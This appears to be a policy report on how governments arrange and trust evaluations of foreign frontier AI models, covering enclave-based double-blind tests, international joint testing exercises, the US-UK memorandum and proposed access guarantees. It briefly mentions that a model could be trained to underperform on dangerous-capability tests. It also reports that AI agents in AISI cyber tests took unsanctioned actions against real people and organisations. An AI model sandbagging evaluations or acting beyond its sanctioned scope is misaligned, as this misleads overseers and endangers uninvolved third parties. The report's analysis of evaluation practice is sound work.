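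*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August 2026 that outside organisations had begun double-blind testing of one of Google's Gemini models. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see their questions or the answers. AVERI, an American AI-auditing research institute, used unreleased questions on subjects such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

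Singapore's pilot is the most encouraging precedent so far for a small country that tests foreign models. Singapore tested an American company's closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, without showing the company its questions. The technical report gives no scores, so the pilot shows that the method can work but not how safe the model was. The model was also small and had been on sale for about a year.

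Trask, Messing and colleagues acknowledge remaining gaps. Some of Google's code was proprietary, and rewriting it so that others could inspect all of it would have been too much work for the project. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google's services also signed and verified the fingerprint, and the enclave was in Google's cloud. An enclave is meant to protect its users from the owner of the computers, but here the owner was Google, the company the testers wanted to keep out. A government with more sensitive data should probably insist on another company's cloud and an independent check, though it would still have to trust the maker of the chips.

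Model size is another problem. The pilot used a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips just to hold its weights, and the chips would have to exchange data without leaking it. The method also suits a fixed list of questions better than an attempt to break safeguards, in which testers adjust each prompt based on the last answer. Both sides have to approve the code before it runs, so they would have to agree on a program that adjusted the prompts automatically.

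*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a 2025 proposal for new AI hardware, would build similar protections into the devices. It gives a further reason to hide the questions: a developer could train its model to do badly on particular tests of dangerous abilities. This risk would matter most to a government that did not trust the developer.

Enclaves may not solve the legal problem. If a British official sends secret questions to an enclave in Virginia, the questions have still left the UK, and the British security authorities would have to accept the encryption as sufficient. An American developer could argue that weights sent to an enclave in London were never released to anyone there, but the US government has not publicly endorsed that argument. For now, enclaves are best suited to questions that are private but not classified, like Singapore's.

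Sharing only conclusions requires none of this equipment. It suits cases where the receiving government already trusts the tester, but even a conclusion can be sensitive if it reveals which safeguard failed. Governments that test together can also use material that needs no protection. In one exercise led by Britain and Singapore, testers used tasks from public benchmarks, according to the AI Security Institute. The results are easier to share but, as with other public tests, harder to trust.

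### When the test itself crosses a border

Tests sometimes reach people abroad who never agreed to take part. During cyber tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, all aimed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The actions came from 10 of the 122 runs. AISI found no resulting harm and notified GitHub, an American company whose platform the agents had used.

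If an AISI test affects computers in another country, at least two countries' laws could apply. Britain can regulate what its own institute does at home, and the country where the computers are can claim jurisdiction because of the effects there. If the people affected live in several countries, each may have a claim. The developer's home government has a weaker claim, since training the model there does not make the developer responsible for how AISI ran the test.

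Criminal law is poorly suited to this situation. Britain's Computer Misuse Act covers acts committed from Britain against computers abroad, but its basic offence must be committed knowingly, and AISI's staff intended the agents to solve an exercise. Prosecutors might have a better case if an institute ignored clear warnings and ran the same test again, because some hacking offences also cover recklessness.

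American law lets people sue foreign states for some injuries and damage to property. In 2017, however, a federal appeals court in Washington held that the whole wrong had to take place in the United States. It dismissed a claim that Ethiopia had hacked a man's computer in Maryland because part of the wrong had happened abroad. AISI could use the same defence if it were sued in the United States over a test that it ran from London. It would have more trouble if its San Francisco staff had run the test on American servers.

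Britain could not easily blame the model for such an intrusion, because a state is normally responsible for what its own agencies do, even when they exceed their instructions. But governments disagree about whether the intrusion would break international law. Britain has argued since 2018 that no general rule of sovereignty forbids a cyber operation merely because it enters another country's systems without permission. France takes a stricter view and could treat an unauthorised intrusion into French systems as a violation. Whether AISI's test had broken international law might therefore depend on which country's computers the agents had reached. AISI now requires its teams to justify giving an agent internet access, which makes it less likely that the question will arise.

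## Relying on tests and promises from other governments

Most countries have no institute that American developers would give access to their models before release, and in September 2026 even Britain's was temporarily excluded. A government without access can instead accept the test results of the developer's home government, test models jointly with other countries, or get the home government to promise access for foreign testers.

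### Accepting the home government's results

If Japan relied on CAISI to test a new American model, it would receive a report or briefing with the scores and perhaps a judgement of how dangerous the model is. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members of the international network of testing institutes agree that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. Japan could therefore check whether the method was sound and, once the model was on sale, rerun some of the tests.

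Rerunning even a small sample of tasks can be an effective check. If one in ten of the reported results were false, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 88 percent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). However, Japan would need the same version of the model, and CAISI often tests versions with weaker safeguards than the public one. A model's answers also vary between runs, so one mismatch would be only weak evidence that a reported result was false.

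Rerunning tests cannot reveal a result that CAISI left out. Canada's institute has argued for maximum transparency, as summarised in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), but would still withhold test data on weapons and cyberattacks and details of how testers got past safeguards. That is sensible, but those are the subjects on which a foreign government most needs detail. CAISI also has national interests to serve, and its parent body, NIST (2026), wrote that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

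The United States would usually want an ally to know about a serious danger, but a warning about an American company's model just before its launch could cost the company sales, so officials might delay it or tone it down. Governments often act on intelligence from allies that they cannot verify, but most of that intelligence concerns enemies rather than the ally's own companies.

It would help Kenya to have a second set of findings to compare with CAISI's, and AISI could provide one. In November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, offered AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). AISI has less reason than CAISI to protect an American developer, but it depends on the developer's goodwill, and apparently the American government's, for access to the model.

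### The US-UK memorandum

Britain and the United States agreed a memorandum on AI testing on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), their two institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, test at least one publicly accessible model together and explore exchanging staff. They would also share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". Because sharing is subject to contracts, a developer's agreement with CAISI could forbid CAISI to pass on what it learned.

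UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* says the agreement also covers shared access to models, but the government's summary contains no such commitment.

The institutes soon began testing models before their public release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers a model that both institutes tested before its release in October 2024. They then tested OpenAI's o1 before its release, comparing it with four earlier models on cyber, biological and software tasks. NIST described the o1 work as "separate but complementary tests", and MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) describes the Claude work as parallel testing with shared results. Each institute had its own access, so it could judge whether the other's scores were plausible. This is a much better check than reading a report, but it requires the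 developer to give both institutes access.

It is unclear whether the memorandum is still in effect. The governments that agreed it have left office and both institutes have changed their names, but neither country appears to have announced its end. A broader technology agreement in September 2025 also provided for the institutes to work together, but the United States reportedly paused that agreement in December 2025 over a trade dispute. The institutes still tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, though this was an easy case because the model was Chinese and already online. When the White House asked American developers in September 2026 to make AISI wait, Britain had no evident right under the memorandum to object.

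### The network's joint exercises

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has published three joint testing exercises. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

| Exercise | Led by | Models tested | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model | General knowledge, invented answers, several languages |
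| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Two open-weight models in the language tests | Safety in ten languages; cybersecurity |
| July 2025 | Singapore, Britain | Three open-weight models and one closed one, all unnamed | AI agents: data leaks, fraud, hacking |

None of the exercises is known to have involved an unreleased model. AISI has not said whether the closed model tested in the third exercise was already on sale.

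The American institute helped lead the first exercise but did not join the third. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the full report on the second exercise's language tests, does not list the institute among the participants. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) confirms that all the other members took part in those tests.

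The third exercise, described in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, produced the most useful results. It covered about 1,500 tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages. One model behaved safely in at most 57 percent of tasks in any language and the other in at most 35 percent, compared with best rates of about 99 percent in an earlier exercise that tested conversation. The AI models used to judge the agents' behaviour disagreed with human reviewers about a quarter of the time, usually by being too lenient. In the hacking tests, faults in the test machines affected 13 to 40 percent of the tasks that the agents failed, so the testers may have underestimated what the agents could do.

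These results matter to any government that relies on another's test scores, because an honest tester with faulty equipment can make a dangerous model look safe. But the network was mainly studying how to test models, and its members did not agree on whether any model was safe enough to release.

Taking part also did not always let a member check the results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines each member's role. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. France and South Korea ran their own variations in the third exercise, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Kenya and Canada have no documented role in running a model in any exercise.

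Kenya wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing, but Singapore ran them. Kenyan reviewers could tell whether an answer in Kiswahili was harmful, which was valuable because the AI judges were least reliable in Kiswahili, Hindi and Telugu. As far as the records show, the reviewers could not check whether Singapore had set up the model properly. Adan and colleagues want each participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the work.

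A home government can also stay out of a joint testing exercise, as the United States did in July 2025. The remaining members can still test open-weight models without it, but they would need the developers' consent to test unreleased closed ones. Adan and colleagues had found no later published exercise by November 2026.

### How the US and the EU came to rely on each other's drug inspectors

Governments already rely on each other's inspections in another field, medicine manufacturing. The United States and the EU accept many of each other's factory inspections, but it took them about two decades to reach that point.

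They signed a first agreement in 1998, which gave them three years to establish that their inspection systems were equivalent. The period ended without the two sides relying on each other's inspections. In 2012 Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clear authority to use inspections by foreign agencies it judged capable, and in 2014 the two sides tried again.

The FDA assessed the inspectorate of each EU country separately. The EU already had a programme in which inspectors from two European countries audited the inspectorate of a third, and FDA staff observed these audits. The FDA also examined each country's laws, inspection reports, staff training and rules on conflicts of interest. European officials assessed the FDA in turn and confirmed in June 2017 that it met their standard. That August the FDA promised confidentiality in return for Europe's full inspection reports.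 The European side made the same promise, so that both could share even companies' trade secrets.

In November 2017 the FDA began relying on factory inspections by eight EU countries. It extended this to the last of the 28 countries then in the EU in July 2019. The FDA and the EU initially left out some products, including vaccines, and each kept the right to inspect a factory itself.

AI testing lacks most of the conditions that made this possible. Drug inspectors check a factory against detailed legal standards for hygiene, record-keeping and quality control. The network completed its first best-practice guidance for AI testing only in 2026, and it covers how to measure a model but not which results should stop a release. The FDA can also block a factory's products from entering the country, while CAISI depends on companies that can withdraw from testing. Both sides had drug factories to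 inspect and could save money by sharing the work, but most states that test AI models have no frontier developer whose test results they could offer in exchange.

The right to inspect is the most important difference. If the FDA hid a bad report on an American factory, European inspectors could ask to visit and keep the medicine out if the company refused. Unlike Japan and Canada, the EU has a similar power over AI models on sale there. Its AI Office could rely on CAISI's results and still order its own evaluation if it doubted them.

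Assessing a testing body takes years, but a government that trusts the body can use each new result immediately. The speed of AI development is therefore less of a problem than the risk that the body itself will change. CAISI's name and priorities have both changed since 2023, so an assessment made in 2024 would be of little use now.

AISI and CAISI could still copy the first steps of the drug agreement by watching each other test a released model and reviewing each other's procedures. This would not require access to any unreleased model.

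### Certifying whole countries

Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an international organisation to certify countries' oversight of AI. It would check whether a government's rules and enforcement met agreed standards, but not inspect individual companies. Certified countries could refuse to import products that used AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries chips. A testing state would then receive an outside audit of American oversight instead of results for each model.

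*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out a similar plan for chips, under which only countries with certified rules could import the most advanced ones. This might influence a country that needs foreign chips, but American companies design most of the best AI chips, and the US government controls their export. The threat of losing imports would therefore be weakest against the United States, the country whose models most testers want to see.

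The United States could also refuse an audit or ignore a poor result, and few countries would ban products that use American AI. The best reply to this objection comes from the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' defences against money laundering and is one of the models for Trager and colleagues' proposal. In 2016 it gave the United States the lowest possible rating for transparency about who owns companies, and in 2021 Congress passed a law requiring many companies to report their owners to the government. Outside assessment can therefore contribute to change even in the United States. But the case also supports the objection, because the Treasury exempted American companies from the requirement in March 2025.

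### Asking for a guarantee of access

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), by two University of Surrey researchers, recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other. These would include published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exceptions for allies and remedies if access fails, as in some agreements on energy and defence supplies. The paper is mainly concerned with keeping models available to companies and the people who defend national infrastructure, so a testing institute would need additional terms.

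A guarantee for AISI could name the staff who may run tests, cover versions without safeguards, and set a maximum wait after American testers receive a model. It could also include an export licence issued in advance. AISI could check whether a model arrived on time and, as far as its own tests could show, whether it was the promised version. But it might never learn about a model that the developer kept secret.

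Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that such assurances are "never fully credible". The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it to others in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite navigation systems. A testing state has no comparable alternative because, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, no country outside the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier models.

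They reply that the dependence is mutual. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, and the Dutch company ASML leads the world in the machines used to make advanced chips. A group of countries could use these strengths to bargain for access. Bargaining this way would probably help more in getting a guarantee than in enforcing it, because the June 2026 export order overrode the developer's commercial interests. A threat to withhold chip machines could also start a much larger dispute.

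A guarantee could still be useful if the United States had to give notice before withdrawing it. The USMCA, for example, requires a country to give six months' notice before leaving. Frontier developers release new models every few weeks or months, so six months' notice would let AISI test several more of them and give Britain time to negotiate. The American government could break its promise to give notice, but it would have to do so openly, whereas the public learned of the September request from a newspaper.

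### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants governments to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* on 22 September that Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to make Britain's testers wait.

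The Compact has four aims: humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should benefit the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The Prime Minister's Office says AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

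The aim of independent checks is the most relevant to foreign testers, but it does not specify which country's experts would do the checking. The United States could accept it and still let only CAISI and American companies test American models. Other governments would then receive only the results Washington chose to share.

One advantage of the G20 over the network of testing institutes is that it includes China, so both governments that host frontier developers would be in the negotiations. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. In September all the G20 members had backed an American-led preference for existing regulators over new AI watchdogs, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026).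 The Compact would not necessarily need a new watchdog, but the United States may resist anything that gives foreigners a say over its developers.

According to Schwab and colleagues, Anton Leicht goes further and argues that international agreements cannot bind an American government that treats control of its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. The best reply in their review comes from people working in the field, who expect voluntary commitments to gradually become shared tests and market expectations. If large customers began to expect the tests in AISI's standards, developers might run them regardless of the White House's view of the Compact. That would give every government better evidence, though most of it would come from the developers.

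Britain might do better to also seek a narrow promise that governments will tell each other whenever they ask a developer to delay or refuse foreign testing, and roughly how long any delay will last. The United States would have less reason to object, because it would keep its power to test first. AISI would still have to wait, but it would know about the delay and could warn ministers that a new model was about to appear untested.
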